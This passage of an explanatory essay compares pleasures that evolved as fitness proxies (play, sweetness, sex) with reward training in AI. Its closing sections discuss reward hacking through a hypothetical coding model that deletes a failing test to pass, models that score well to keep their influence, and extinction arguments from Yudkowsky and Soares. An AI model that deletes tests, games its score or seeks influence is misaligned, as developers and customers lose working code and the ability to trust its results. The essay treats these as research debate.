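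The researchers then recorded 85 neurons in this region in five rats. Sixteen of them, mostly in the part called the lateral columns, fired strongly both when the rats lay on their backs being tickled and when they chased the hand. Tickling involves a lot of touch and little movement, while chasing involves the reverse, so these neurons probably responded to something the two share. When the researchers used light to silence the lateral columns in three rats, those rats spent less time playing with a companion than control rats did. The samples were very small. The experiments show that rats need this region for normal play, but they don't show that its activity is pleasant.

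Rats seem to inherit at least part of their taste for play. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, researchers limited how some young rats could play, but these rats responded to tickling as positively as the others.

### Opioids and dopamine

The difference between liking and wanting appears in play too. *Nuancing ‘Emotional’ Social Play*, a 2024 review, reports that morphine makes rats start playing more often and for longer. It doesn't make them less anxious, so feeling safer doesn't explain the increase. In 2011 Viviana Trezza and colleagues found that blocking opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region in the forebrain, stopped rats from developing a preference for the place where they had played.

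Dopamine affects how hard rats will work for play. Marijke Achterberg and colleagues (2016) made rats press a lever more and more times for each chance to play. A drug that raises dopamine made the rats press more, but they played no more than usual when they got the chance. Cocaine also made them press more, but they then played less. Blocking dopamine receptors prevented the extra pressing but not the drop in play.

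A rat can therefore want play more without playing more when it gets the chance. It is harder to show that opioids make play more pleasant, because a playing rat has no facial reaction as well understood as licking its lips at sugar. The 50 kHz calls are not a reliable measure of liking either, since drugs that raise dopamine also cause rats to make them.

### What play costs

If play used no energy and carried no risk, selection would have little to act on, and an animal could enjoy it for no reason. Play often uses little energy. For kittens, it takes at most about 9% of what they use in a day. The danger can matter much more. Robert Harcourt watched South American fur seal pups on the coast of Peru, where sea lions hunt them. Sea lions killed 26 pups during the study, and 22 of those had been playing in shallow water, although pups spend only a small part of their time playing. Lee and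 Moss (2014), in *African Elephant Play, Competence and Social Complexity*, cite a study that linked play among infant chimpanzees to catching disease.

Play can also slow growth. Andreas Berghänel and colleagues found that wild infant Assamese macaques in Thailand grew more slowly, but mastered difficult movements earlier, if they spent more time running and climbing in play. Pod Academy's *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys* adds that young males played more than females and grew more slowly, especially while practising skills needed for fighting.

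Sometimes the mother pays. In a population of feral horses, the mares whose foals played most lost the most body condition.

### Hungry and frightened animals

Many animals play less when conditions are poor. Lee and Moss saw elephant calves in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, play much less during a drought. Meleen's *Bears And Play*, a ranger's account from Katmai National Park in Alaska, describes brown bears that spend July looking for the next fish and often play in September, when they are full of salmon.

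These observations don't prove that food affects how much animals play, because droughts and seasons change other things as well. Lynda Sharpe and colleagues provided better evidence by giving extra food to wild meerkats, which then played more.

Fear has a similar effect. Gloveli and colleagues tickled rats on a raised platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious. The rats called much less, and the neurons that responded to both play and tickling fired at a median of about 9 times a second instead of 11.

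It makes sense for selection to have made animals play mostly when they are fed and safe. Animals can usually put off play, and a starving or hunted animal may not live long enough to benefit from it. A well-fed animal in a safe place loses less by playing, which is also the usual explanation for why captive animals often play more than wild ones. Burghardt has argued that play appears when animals have energy and time to spare. Captivity provides both, but captive animals also have little else to do, so they may play more because they are bored.

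Some animals play even when they aren't well fed. The macaques in Thailand kept playing in seasons when food was scarcer. Adult polar bears play while fasting on the shore of Hudson Bay (Bissonnette, 2020, *Adult polar bear behaviour*), though a fasting bear may still have plenty of stored fat. Captive otters juggle stones more when they are likely to be hungry, according to *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, and those that juggled more were no faster at getting food out of a puzzle. If play has to occur in a relaxed animal, a researcher may decide that a hungry otter juggling stones isn't playing, which would make the link between play and comfort true by definition.

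This check on play resembles the way sugar becomes less pleasant once we have had enough, but it responds only to the animal's present condition. A young dolphin has nothing like the gut's sugar signal to show whether its games will help it as an adult.

### Do playful animals leave more young?

The best evidence that play has later benefits comes from dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Two or three adult males there work together to keep a female with them, sometimes for weeks, synchronising their movements and calls. Juveniles play at this years before they can breed, taking turns in the male and female roles. The Sarasota Dolphin Research Program's *Playful Young Male Dolphins in Western Australia Grow Up* reports that young males also make the popping sound that adult males use to keep a female close, though with a less regular rhythm.

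Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Juvenile social play predicts adult reproductive success in male bottlenose dolphins*, tested whether practice through play leads to more offspring, using observations of individual juvenile males from 1998 to 2003 and up to 22 years of genetic paternity data for each. Males that had spent more time playing the male role later fathered more calves.

This study counted offspring, which hardly any research on play has done. But it measured only one kind of play, and other kinds, such as chasing seaweed, might have no benefit. In Smaglik's *Dolphins Who Practice Courtship When Young Reproduce More as Adults*, Kathryn Holmes also says that many of the juveniles the team studies die before adulthood. A comparison of adult males would miss any that sharks killed because they were playing.

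Friendship could explain the result as well as practice can. The University of Zurich reported on an earlier study of 85 males in the same bay, in which those with strong bonds to many allies fathered the most offspring. Holmes and colleagues found that juveniles with stronger bonds were more likely to synchronise their play. *Lifetime stability of social traits in bottlenose dolphins* suggests that a sociable young dolphin tends to stay sociable. Such a male might play more when young and have more allies later, and those allies might win him females. Play may also help build those alliances, in which case it would still contribute to his success.

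Most other studies measured survival instead of offspring. Robert and Johanna Fagen watched brown bears on Admiralty Island in Alaska for ten years. Cubs that played more in their first summer were more likely to survive to the end of their second. This was still true after the Fagens accounted for the cubs' condition, their mothers and the salmon supply. In the feral horses, foals that played more survived better and were in better condition as yearlings, even though their mothers weaned them earlier.

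Lee and Moss followed their elephants for more than 30 years. Leaving out the drought years, the more playful calves lived to 23.6 years on average and the less playful ones to 19.9. But play did not predict when the 73 females or 61 males studied began to reproduce. Calves that died before the age of five had also played about as much as those that lived past 25, and only those that died between those ages had played less. If play simply showed which calves were weak, we might expect the ones that died youngest to have played least.

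Sharpe looked for several of the benefits that biologists expect from play in a study of meerkats and didn't find them. Young meerkats that play-fought more were no more likely to win the adult fights that decide which animals become dominant and so do most of the breeding. Play did not seem to reduce aggression, and meerkats did not tend to leave the group with their favourite playmates.

Play might still be useful to meerkats. If selection has already brought the amount of play close to the best level, animals that play slightly more or less than average should do about equally well, and the slope of fitness on play would be nearly flat. Sharpe's results count against the idea that more play makes a meerkat a better fighter, but they don't show what would happen to one that never played.

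### Healthy animals may simply play more

The most common mistake in this area is to read a correlation between play and later success as proof that play caused the success. Healthy, well-fed animals play more, and healthy, well-fed animals also live longer. An invented example shows how large a misleading correlation this can produce. Suppose that half of 100 bear cubs are healthy and half are sickly, that most of the healthy ones play a lot, and that play has no effect on survival at all:

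| | Play a lot | Play little |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy cubs | 32 of 40 survive | 8 of 10 survive |
| Sickly cubs | 4 of 10 survive | 16 of 40 survive |
| All cubs | 36 of 50 survive (72%) | 24 of 50 survive (48%) |

Healthy cubs have an 80% chance of surviving and sickly cubs a 40% chance, however much they play. But a biologist who couldn't tell healthy cubs from sickly ones would find that playful cubs survive far more often, because healthy cubs play more.

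The Fagens tried to control for health by comparing cubs in similar condition, but nobody can see everything about a wild bear's health. The problem is clear in the horses, where colts whose mothers were in good condition played more. Such a colt may survive because his mother can spare more milk, and his play may be a by-product of that extra milk.

Better feeding alone does not explain the macaque results as easily, because the playful infants grew more slowly than the others. They seem to have used energy for play that could have gone into growth, and to have learned to move well as a result. This is good evidence that play improves motor skill, but the study did not follow the infants long enough to count their offspring.

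The most reliable way to test whether play has later benefits is to change how much animals play. Ryan and colleagues did this with wild Belding's ground squirrels in California, which do nearly all their playing in their first two weeks above ground. They randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups. Whenever squirrels in one group started to play, an observer walked towards them until they stopped. In a second group, an observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish. The third group played undisturbed.

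At the start and end of the play period, the researchers measured how close a person could get before a squirrel noticed and before it fled. The 115 squirrels became warier as they grew, but those that had lost play time did not become as wary as the other two groups. Because the squirrels were assigned to groups at random, differences in health are unlikely to explain this. But the squirrels that lost play time may have become used to people walking straight at them, which is also what the person did in the test. The observer's walks through the second group only partly rule that out.

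Wariness is only an indirect measure of reproductive success. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which female squirrels that played more when young were more likely to raise a litter to weaning as yearlings, but that is also a correlation. An experiment that interrupted play and then counted each squirrel's young over several years would give much better evidence of whether play increases reproductive success.

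### Video games

People in rich countries have more food and safety than almost any wild animal, so the hunger and danger that limit play elsewhere seldom affect them. They also have video games, which fit Burghardt's criteria for play fairly well. A game can resemble fighting or exploring with no immediate use, and people play it for its own sake.

Games may even be a supernormal stimulus for play. As young ground squirrels grew, they climbed larger and larger boxes, and *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels* (2004) took this as support for the idea that animals choose the play that challenges them most. Programmers have given learning programs a similar preference, called artificial curiosity. Game designers can keep supplying challenges that are just hard enough, even after a squirrel would have run out of larger boxes. The comparison to a supernormal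 stimulus is plausible, but it needs the kind of test that biologists ran with beetles and bottles.

Two studies bear on whether human play has decoupled from fitness. The economist Mark Aguiar and colleagues estimated that improvements in games and other computer entertainment since 2004 explained about half the increase in leisure time among American men in their twenties, who were also working fewer hours. Scott South and Lei Lei found that more computer gaming was one of the factors behind a decline in casual sex among young American men, along with less drinking and more men living with their parents (*Why Are Fewer Young Adults Having Casual Sex?*, 2021).

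Neither study counted children. Casual sex leads to few births where people use contraception, and a man who works less in his twenties may still have a family in his thirties. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, as with the bears. Men who have no partner or job have more time for games, so gaming could be correlated with childlessness without causing it. Some games might even help people have children, since players make friends and occasionally meet partners through them.

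We also lack a baseline for the comparison. In dolphins, one kind of play at least correlates with the number of calves. For people, we would first need to know whether children who played more in the past later had more children, and whether the kind of play mattered. Researchers could follow a large group from childhood to their forties and compare siblings, much as the Swedish study of body weight did, though a healthier child might still play more than a sickly sibling.

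## What keeps a pleasure tied to fitness and what breaks the tie

Taste, sex and play can each lose their connection with fitness in different ways. A diet drink tastes sweet without containing sugar, while a couple using a condom have real sex but prevent pregnancy. Comparing the three suggests six conditions that affect how well a pleasure keeps tracking fitness when an animal's surroundings change.

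| Condition | Taste | Sex | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy cause the benefit? | No. Sweetness only accompanies sugar, which provides the energy | Yes. Mating leads to conception | Perhaps. Play may build skills, or healthy animals may simply play more |
| Does a later check correct it? | Yes. Gut signals change preferences within days | Hardly at all | None known |
| Does it have an upper limit? | Yes, though some foods get past it | Yes, but desire soon returns | Partly. Hunger and fear usually stop it |
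| Can the agent make the cue without the consequence? | Yes, with sweeteners | Yes, with contraception | Probably, with video games |
| Does selection still act on the failure? | Weakly, mainly through early obesity | Strongly, because the failure is a missing birth | Unknown |
| How new is the change in surroundings? | Sweeteners: about six human generations | The pill: fewer than three | Video games: about two |

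No single row determines whether a pleasure stays tied to fitness. Taste does worst on the first condition, because sweetness itself provides no nutrition, but it has the best later checks, and trials have found little harm from sweeteners. Sex has the most direct link to its benefit, but that link helps only while nothing interrupts it, and little corrects sex that fails to produce young. Male quail, for instance, kept copulating with a cloth object after the object no longer led to a female.

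An upper limit such as satiety protects an animal only partly, because it restricts how much the animal takes but not what it chooses. The forager that ate only the sweetest of six foods would have starved even with a normal sense of fullness, because that food contained no energy.

### Eggs and beaks

Extreme choices are most dangerous with supernormal stimuli, a term the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen coined. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes his finding that birds with small, pale blue, speckled eggs preferred to sit on giant, bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots. Barrett told Rorotoko that the plaster eggs were so large that the birds kept sliding off and had to climb back on.

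Color matters as well as size. Ringed plovers lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles, but Ghirlanda and Enquist's *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* cites a 1937 experiment in which the plovers preferred artificial eggs with black speckles on white. Herring gulls given a choice of two grey eggs on the rim of the nest consistently took the lighter one, but they did not reliably prefer a pure white egg to a grey one.

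Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to make the parent bring up food. Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads and reported in 1950 that the strongest stimulus was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, even though it looked nothing like a head.

They did not test this result statistically, but Ross-Smith did so with a related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009). The 31 chicks came from an incubator and had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and a card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. They clearly preferred the rod, but pecked it only about a quarter more often.

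Ross-Smith then showed other chicks model heads that each had one feature of the rod. White stripes increased pecking most, followed by a red bill, while extra length or thinness made little difference. The four increases add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the 10.5 extra pecks that the complete rod drew compared with the ordinary head. The rod can draw more pecks than a head because it combines features that each add some, and no real gull's bill has them all.

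Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the rod resembles a parent's bill seen from below. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of that view, and chicks pecked it no more than the side view. The rod also has white stripes, which no gull has on its bill. Ross-Smith suggested instead that the rod looks like food, because parents often feed young chicks reddish, segmented worms. In earlier work on another gull species, chicks called when they faced a model head but stayed almost silent in front of a rod, even while pecking it hard. The rod may therefore exaggerate the features of a worm rather than a beak, though Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system.

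### Why responses run past the natural range

Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, explained such preferences by which errors selection had penalised. A bird that preferred objects smaller than its eggs might sit on pebbles and lose its brood. But if no bird ever found an egg-like object twice the normal size in its nest, a preference for one did no harm, and "the bigger the better" worked as well as a more exact rule. Likewise, "the sweeter the better" would have served a forager well when the sweetest things it could find were fruit and honey.

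More generally, *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* states that a preference for the supernormal can evolve when animals gain more from choosing slightly exaggerated things than they lose from choosing things that are too exaggerated. The researchers studied a small African fish that lives in empty snail shells, and offered each fish seven 3D-printed shells of different sizes. The largest shell was three standard deviations above the average size in the wild, and the fish's favourite size was on average 2.6 standard deviations above it. Shells that large are rare in nature, so wild fish seldom act on this preference, and selection has few chances to change it.

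Ghirlanda and Enquist offer a different explanation, which starts from the sense organs. Any object produces a pattern of activity *s* in an animal's receptors. Their model compares it with the pattern from something the animal responds to, s⁺, and the pattern from something it ignores, s⁻:

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

The dot means that we multiply the activity of each receptor in one pattern by its activity in the other and add up the results. The higher d is, the stronger the response. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that a plover had just two receptors, one for the brightness of the speckles and one for the brightness of the shell around them. With the real egg as s⁺ and the nest as s⁻, some invented values give:

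| | Speckles | Shell | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real egg | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Artificial egg | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The artificial egg scores highest because it differs from the nest in the same way as the real egg does, but by more. The model predicts only the order of the three, so a plover wouldn't necessarily respond four times as strongly to the artificial egg.

This explanation is compatible with Staddon's. A nervous system that compares objects in this way will tend to respond more strongly to exaggerated ones, and selection won't remove the tendency if animals never meet such objects. But the sense-organ model also predicts where responses should stop rising. Ghirlanda and Enquist's review *A century of generalization* (2003) found, in animals from insects to mammals, that responses often keep rising as a stimulus becomes more intense, such as brighter or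 louder. When a change only rearranges the same amount of stimulation, as a change of colour roughly does, responses peak close to what the animal already knows.

Even a response to intensity can weaken when the cue becomes too intense. *How male sound pressure level influences phonotaxis* found that female field crickets moved most strongly towards a male's call when it was one standard deviation louder than average, and less strongly when it was two standard deviations louder. Some expected supernormal effects don't appear. Young cuckoos are thought to get extra food from other birds by begging with unusual intensity. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows. The parents did not bring more food, and the males brought less. We therefore can't assume that exaggerating an effective cue will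 make it work better.

### Stretching the idea to cover people

Barrett thinks supernormal stimuli can help explain "most areas of modern human woe", including obesity, television, pornography and war. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* uses them to explain why people spend so much time on art.

Critics argue that this stretches the idea too far. Tinbergen and his colleague Konrad Lorenz developed it as part of a theory in which a simple sign triggers an inborn mechanism that releases a fixed sequence of behaviour. Biologists who study animal behaviour have since dropped most of that theory. Without that theory, calling chocolate a supernormal stimulus describes how strongly people respond to it but doesn't explain why.

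The critics also question the standard example of sugary and fatty food. People may eat too much of it because of how the body controls appetite, even if they don't find it more attractive than other food. Hall's trial supports this objection, since the volunteers ate more on an ultra-processed diet even though they found it no more pleasant.

Culture also distinguishes people from beetles attracted to beer bottles. People make most of their own temptations, teach each other to enjoy or avoid them, and sometimes tax or ban them. Barrett partly agrees, arguing that people can recognise and resist a supernormal stimulus, and that habit changes what they enjoy.

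The idea can still be useful where researchers identify the natural cue, exaggerate it and measure the response. Barrett describes such a test with teddy bears, which toy makers have gradually given more babyish faces. Children aged six to eight chose a babyish bear three times as often as one with adult features. But four-year-olds chose the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often as the babyish one, so the preference isn't simply present from birth. Barrett also uses atomic bombs as an example, but they can't be tested this way because it isn't clear what natural object a bomb exaggerates.

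Even a successful test would show only that people respond strongly, not whether they have fewer descendants as a result. Selection has had little time to adjust a new pleasure, but the pleasure may still serve fitness. The pleasure of coming into a heated house on a freezing night has a new source, but the heating also helps keep babies alive. Yong and Kanazawa, in *Why Evolutionary Mismatches Are Ubiquitous While Evolutionary Matches Are Rare*, call cases where technology brings our surroundings closer to our evolved needs "evolutionary matches". They think such cases are rare, but point out that researchers seldom discuss them, while studies of mismatches are abundant.

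### How long selection takes to repair a proxy

When a pleasure stops tracking fitness, selection can in principle restore the link. Some failures are so harmful that selection acts on them at once. Edge's *Selection and Perception* describes dragonflies that find water for their eggs by the way its surface polarises light. Oil polarises light more strongly than water does, so some dragonflies choose pools of oil and die. Wherever oil is common, dragonflies with an inherited tendency to avoid it would have a large advantage.

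Most failures cost less, and the *breeder's equation* gives a rough idea of how quickly selection can correct them:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the average of a trait among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus its average in the whole population. Heritability, h², is the share of that difference that passes to the children. R is the resulting change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

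Suppose that a trait which would restore the tie, such as a stronger wish for children, has a heritability of 0.2, and that S is 0.1 standard deviations. Then

R = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation

At that rate, the population needs 50 generations to move by one standard deviation, or about 1,250 years at 25 years per generation. Fewer than three generations have passed since the contraceptive pill was introduced, enough for selection to move the trait by about 0.05 standard deviations. Even counting from the first rubber condoms in the 1850s, the change is only about 0.14 standard deviations.

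The inputs are illustrative and were not measured for any particular pleasure. Doubling both would cut the time to a little over 300 years, and halving both would raise it to 5,000 years. The calculation assumes that both stay constant for 50 generations. This is unlikely, because even the genetic variants associated with large families differ between countries and periods.

An S of 0.1 is fairly weak selection. In the earlier example of births recovering over five generations, a trait with that S would have a correlation of only about 0.13 with the number of children. Births recovered faster in that example because the trait was the number of children itself, so the correlation was 1 and S was about 0.79. Selection on a wish or a pleasure is slower to the extent that having more of it doesn't lead to more children.

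A mouse's gut can correct a preference for sweetener within days. Selection would need many generations, and by then the mouse's food might have changed again. A check that works within a lifetime is therefore the best protection when surroundings change quickly, provided it responds to something closer to the target than the original cue is.

### Predictions that could be false

If these conditions matter in general, they should apply to any animal or machine that selection or training has shaped through a proxy. To test the predictions below, a researcher has to measure the target directly and compare systems that are otherwise alike.

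1. Systems rewarded for a mere sign of success will lose more of the target, once the sign can occur without the success, than systems rewarded for a step that produces success. If both lose equally, the distinction between causing and accompanying doesn't matter.
2. A system that learns from a later check on the consequences will gradually give up an empty cue. The prediction fails if the system pursues the cue just as hard after many such checks.
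3. When a reward stops growing beyond some amount, hard pursuit will do less damage than when the reward has no limit. But the limit won't stop the system from choosing a worthless source of reward, so a system that avoided such sources because of the limit alone would also count against this account.
4. Giving a system an easy way to make the cue for itself will decouple the proxy at a lower level of effort or skill. This is false if systems that could easily make the cue keep achieving as much of the target as those that couldn't.
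5. A system that was penalised for choosing too little of something, but never for choosing too much, will prefer amounts larger than any it met before. If its preference peaks inside the familiar range, Staddon's explanation does not apply to it.
6. Failures will become rarer over successive generations only if systems that fail leave fewer copies and the difference is heritable. A steady decline without both would mean that something other than selection was making the correction.
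7. The gap between proxy and target will widen when surroundings change faster than the system's quickest effective check can respond. The prediction is wrong if systems with slow checks keep up with rapid change as well as systems with fast ones.

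## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution

Anyone applying such predictions to an AI model must first decide which part of its training corresponds to natural selection and which part corresponds to an animal's life. Writers on AI have drawn this comparison in at least three ways, and each leads to a different prediction about the same model.

### From ice cream to AI

The best-known argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares, who is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) outlines the book, and Soares explained much of the reasoning on a podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The argument runs roughly as follows:

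1. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. It shaped their desires only indirectly, through what those desires led them to do.
2. It therefore produced people who enjoy sweetness and sex, not people who set out to have as many descendants as possible.
3. For a long time the difference hardly showed, because the sweet foods people could find were nourishing and sex led to children.
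4. Once people had the technology, they made ice cream, sucralose and contraceptives.
5. Developers can't put a wish to help people directly into a model either. They reward outward signs of helpfulness, such as a user's approval.
6. The model will therefore come to want things that merely went along with high scores. When it has more knowledge and power than it had in training, it will get those things in ways its developers never wanted.

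AI Frontiers gives an extreme example of the last step, an AI that drugs people to make them express happiness. The book goes on to argue that a powerful enough AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own ends. That conclusion also depends on how capable AI becomes and how well people can control it, and we can't infer either from the history of ice cream.

The argument predicts that a model will behave well in training and worse once it can do more, but it doesn't predict what the model will want. *And it was surprisingly good* discusses Yudkowsky's illustration of this, in which aliens who knew how our sense of taste evolved would expect us to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes. The writer made the dish and liked it. The aliens would have been wrong about what we buy but fairly close about what we enjoy, so knowing how a system was shaped may at least narrow down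 what it will want.

The human examples are weaker than they look, because trials of sweeteners have found little harm and births fell largely because people wanted fewer children. But contraception does show that people who can choose their family size don't choose the largest family they could raise. Step 4 depends only on this point.

### Three ways to match training with evolution

Suppose developers train a model to write code, scoring it 1 when its code passes a set of tests and 0 when it doesn't. They keep the test files locked throughout training. Later, on a customer's computer, the model is working on a program that keeps failing one test, and it finds that it can delete the test. Deleting it would produce a pass without a working program, much as sucralose produces sweetness without energy.

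Yudkowsky and Soares match natural selection with training, and the genome with the model's weights. A person choosing a dessert then corresponds to a finished model at work. We can call this the *evolution mapping*, and the mathematics of selection gives it some support. If a type of animal makes up a share *x* of a population, and there is no mutation, its share changes in one generation by

x × (its fitness − average fitness) / average fitness

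If a type makes up 10% of a population and its fitness is 20% above average, its share rises to 12% in the next generation. Simple reward training works in a similar way, because outputs that score above the baseline become more likely. But this calculation only describes what becomes more common, and it would be the same whether an animal ate sugar because it liked it or because it had worked out what its genes needed.

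If training corresponds to evolution, the model may well delete the test the first time it can. In training, passing the tests nearly always went with working code, so the model could have come to want either. Understanding that the customer wants a working program wouldn't stop it, just as understanding what sex is for doesn't stop people from using condoms. A more capable model would find more shortcuts of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares don't have to predict this particular shortcut, since they think a model might want something much stranger than passing tests.

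Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, matches the two processes differently. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) criticises the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI under control, as human abilities leapt ahead of evolution. Pope compares training to a human life, because brains learn throughout life from rewards and from errors in their own predictions. He compares evolution to the earlier work of choosing the score and the learning rule. On this *lifetime mapping*, someone who grew up with ice cream and someone who grew up without it are two separately trained systems, rather than one trained system in two settings.

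Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, similarly compares the genome with the code a programmer writes to train a model. The code contains the learning rule and the rewards but not what the model will learn. Byrnes doesn't find this comforting, because a capable learner with badly chosen rewards can learn the wrong things very well.

Under the lifetime mapping, the model's behavior depends on what it did in training. It never deleted a test there, so no score strengthened that habit, and we would expect it to keep trying to fix the program. Olds's rats also had no interest in the pedal until pressing it had given them current. If the developers had left some tests unlocked and the model had raised its score by deleting them, it would probably delete this one too.

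But animals don't always need such experience. Many adults would like ice cream the first time they tasted it, and the rats short of salt went straight to a lever that had previously brought them only something unpleasant. An animal still has its evolved reward system in every new situation, while a finished model usually runs without its scorer. The lifetime mapping is therefore less reassuring about a model that keeps learning from rewards while people use it.

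Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human preferences, prefers a third comparison. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training, and suggests animal breeding instead. In this *breeding mapping*, training still corresponds to selection, but a breeder chooses the criteria, watches the results and makes corrections. Christiano tentatively concludes that people bred for friendliness and *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction, would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. He also tentatively suggests that if the friendliest and cleverest people ran the breeding carefully, these traits might break down only at abilities far beyond ours.

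*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to the breeding of dogs. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay doesn't claim that this would hold at every level of ability, since superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who loved them more and played with them all day.

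If AI training corresponds to selective breeding, the model's behaviour depends on which ways of cheating the developers anticipated. If they included some tests in training that the model could delete, and gave a score of 0 for deleting them, the model should leave tests alone in similar situations. But it might still write code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers if nobody checked for that, much as breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

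| | Evolution mapping | Lifetime mapping | Breeding mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection corresponds to | Training | Choosing the score and learning rule | Training, with a breeder in charge |
| The genome corresponds to | The model's weights | The training code | The model's weights |
| An individual's life corresponds to | The model in use | Training | The model in trials and in use |
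| Will the model delete the test? | Probably, or it will take some other shortcut | Only if training rewarded something similar | Not if the developers checked for it |

### Switching in the middle of an argument

Writers on both sides make the mistake of switching mappings partway through an argument. A pessimist might say that evolution trained people for fitness, yet children who grow up with sweets learn to crave them, so a trained model will learn to crave whatever it encounters in deployment. This argument starts by treating evolution as training but then relies on what a child learns during life, and a model whose weights no longer change doesn't learn that way. To be consistent, the pessimist could argue from an adult's enjoyment of a first spoonful of ice cream, which requires no learning, or could treat childhood as training and ask what the model's training rewarded.

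An optimist can make the same mistake by arguing that a well-trained model won't delete the test because developers choose what to reward, as breeders do, and decent people seldom cheat when they get a new opportunity. But decent people grew up with evolved feelings, such as guilt and sympathy, that shaped what they learned. The comparison with breeding gives no reason to think that developers have given a model anything equivalent.

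We can use different mappings for different questions, as long as we can defend each mapping for the question it helps answer. Breeding, for instance, is a good comparison for how developers choose criteria, but a poor one for how quickly a model learns.

### Whether a model wants its reward

Alex Turner, who has worked with Pope on a version of the lifetime mapping, raised a more basic objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Reward strengthens whatever led to it, but it doesn't follow that the learner has any idea of reward or wants it. The coding model may have learned to look for errors and fix them without learning to care about its score.

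*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* uses this point against Yudkowsky and Soares. Dogs adapted to the homes and farms where people kept them, not to the goal of spreading their genes in any surroundings. Models likewise adapt to the tasks they meet in training. On this view, objecting that people don't maximise fitness is like objecting that a model doesn't maximise its score in every setting, which nobody wanted it to do.

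This objection refutes the claim that a model must want reward because rewards shaped it, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't make that claim. Soares told Clearer Thinking that models seem to acquire "shallow, superficial drives for proxies of the training targets". If a model doesn't want its score, it may want what its developers intended or something else that happened to correlate with the score, and Turner's argument doesn't show which.

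Some of the confusion arises because fitness has two counterparts in AI: the score, which determines what training makes more likely, and what the developers intended. The coding model is scored on whether its program passes, but the developers intended the program to work. Evolution had no intentions, so the biological case has no such difference. People's failure to maximise fitness is evidence that a trained system needn't pursue the score. To judge whether it will do what the developers intended, we need to know how well the score matched their intention and what the model learned.

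Christiano agrees with Turner that training on a reward doesn't generally produce a model that wants reward. But he worries that, at some level of ability, models with very different motives would all score well because doing so helps them keep their influence. This idea also appears in the behavioural selection model, an account of which motives would survive training. As a model understands more about its training, its good scores become weaker evidence of what it wants.

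### Whether evolution failed at all

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection had no single fixed target, because fitness describes how strongly selection acts, while the traits selection favours vary with the circumstances. A storm can favour small sparrows, for example, even if small size isn't an advantage every winter. By contrast, someone who trains a model to classify pictures always selects for correct labels. If the analogy holds, such a model should be much more likely than an animal to do what it was selected to do.

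A constant criterion removes one cause of failure, but it can still be ambiguous. Soares gives the example of a model that learns from users' approval. If none of the users in training are vulnerable to delusions, approval is consistent with both "help the user" and "flatter the user", and more of the same data won't distinguish them. Similarly, we can't tell from ten million tasks with locked tests whether the coding model wants passes or working programs. Developers also change their criteria when they add new tasks and scorers.

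Sotala also questions the usual story about contraception, in which selection made people care about sex and modern technology suddenly separated sex from having children. Most of the fall in American fertility came before the pill, which supports this doubt.

Jacob Cannell goes further and denies that evolution failed. In the debate *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, the case for evolution's success is that humans do enormously well when measured by fitness. There are about eight billion of us, while all the other great apes together number under a million. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* likewise argues that humanity is plausibly doing astonishingly well by natural selection's standards. *Biomimetic alignment* proposes that AI developers study how selection has kept animals' brains serving their genes over 540 million years.

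These numbers are limited evidence because selection compares individuals within a population, so a species can multiply while some of its members have far fewer children than they could. People also regularly trade fitness against other things they care about, as Soares wrote in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Soares argues that if an AI valued goodness only as much as we value fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good. One reader replied to *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* that success so far doesn't show that our drives would keep serving fitness if our surroundings changed enough.

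Cannell's figures count against any claim that a proxy must fail as soon as the agent that has it becomes intelligent. Human drives kept producing population growth through the invention of farming, cities and modern medicine. It is less clear whether they will continue to, now that birth rates have fallen so far.

### Whether the argument can be tested

Soares describes two theories that someone might have held about early humans: that they care about reproduction itself, or that they care about things that lead to it for now. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will have more children in the ancestral environment, so seeing this happen wouldn't favour either one. Soares says that helpful AI models likewise don't favour the hopeful theory or the gloomy one, because both predict that models will mostly be helpful.

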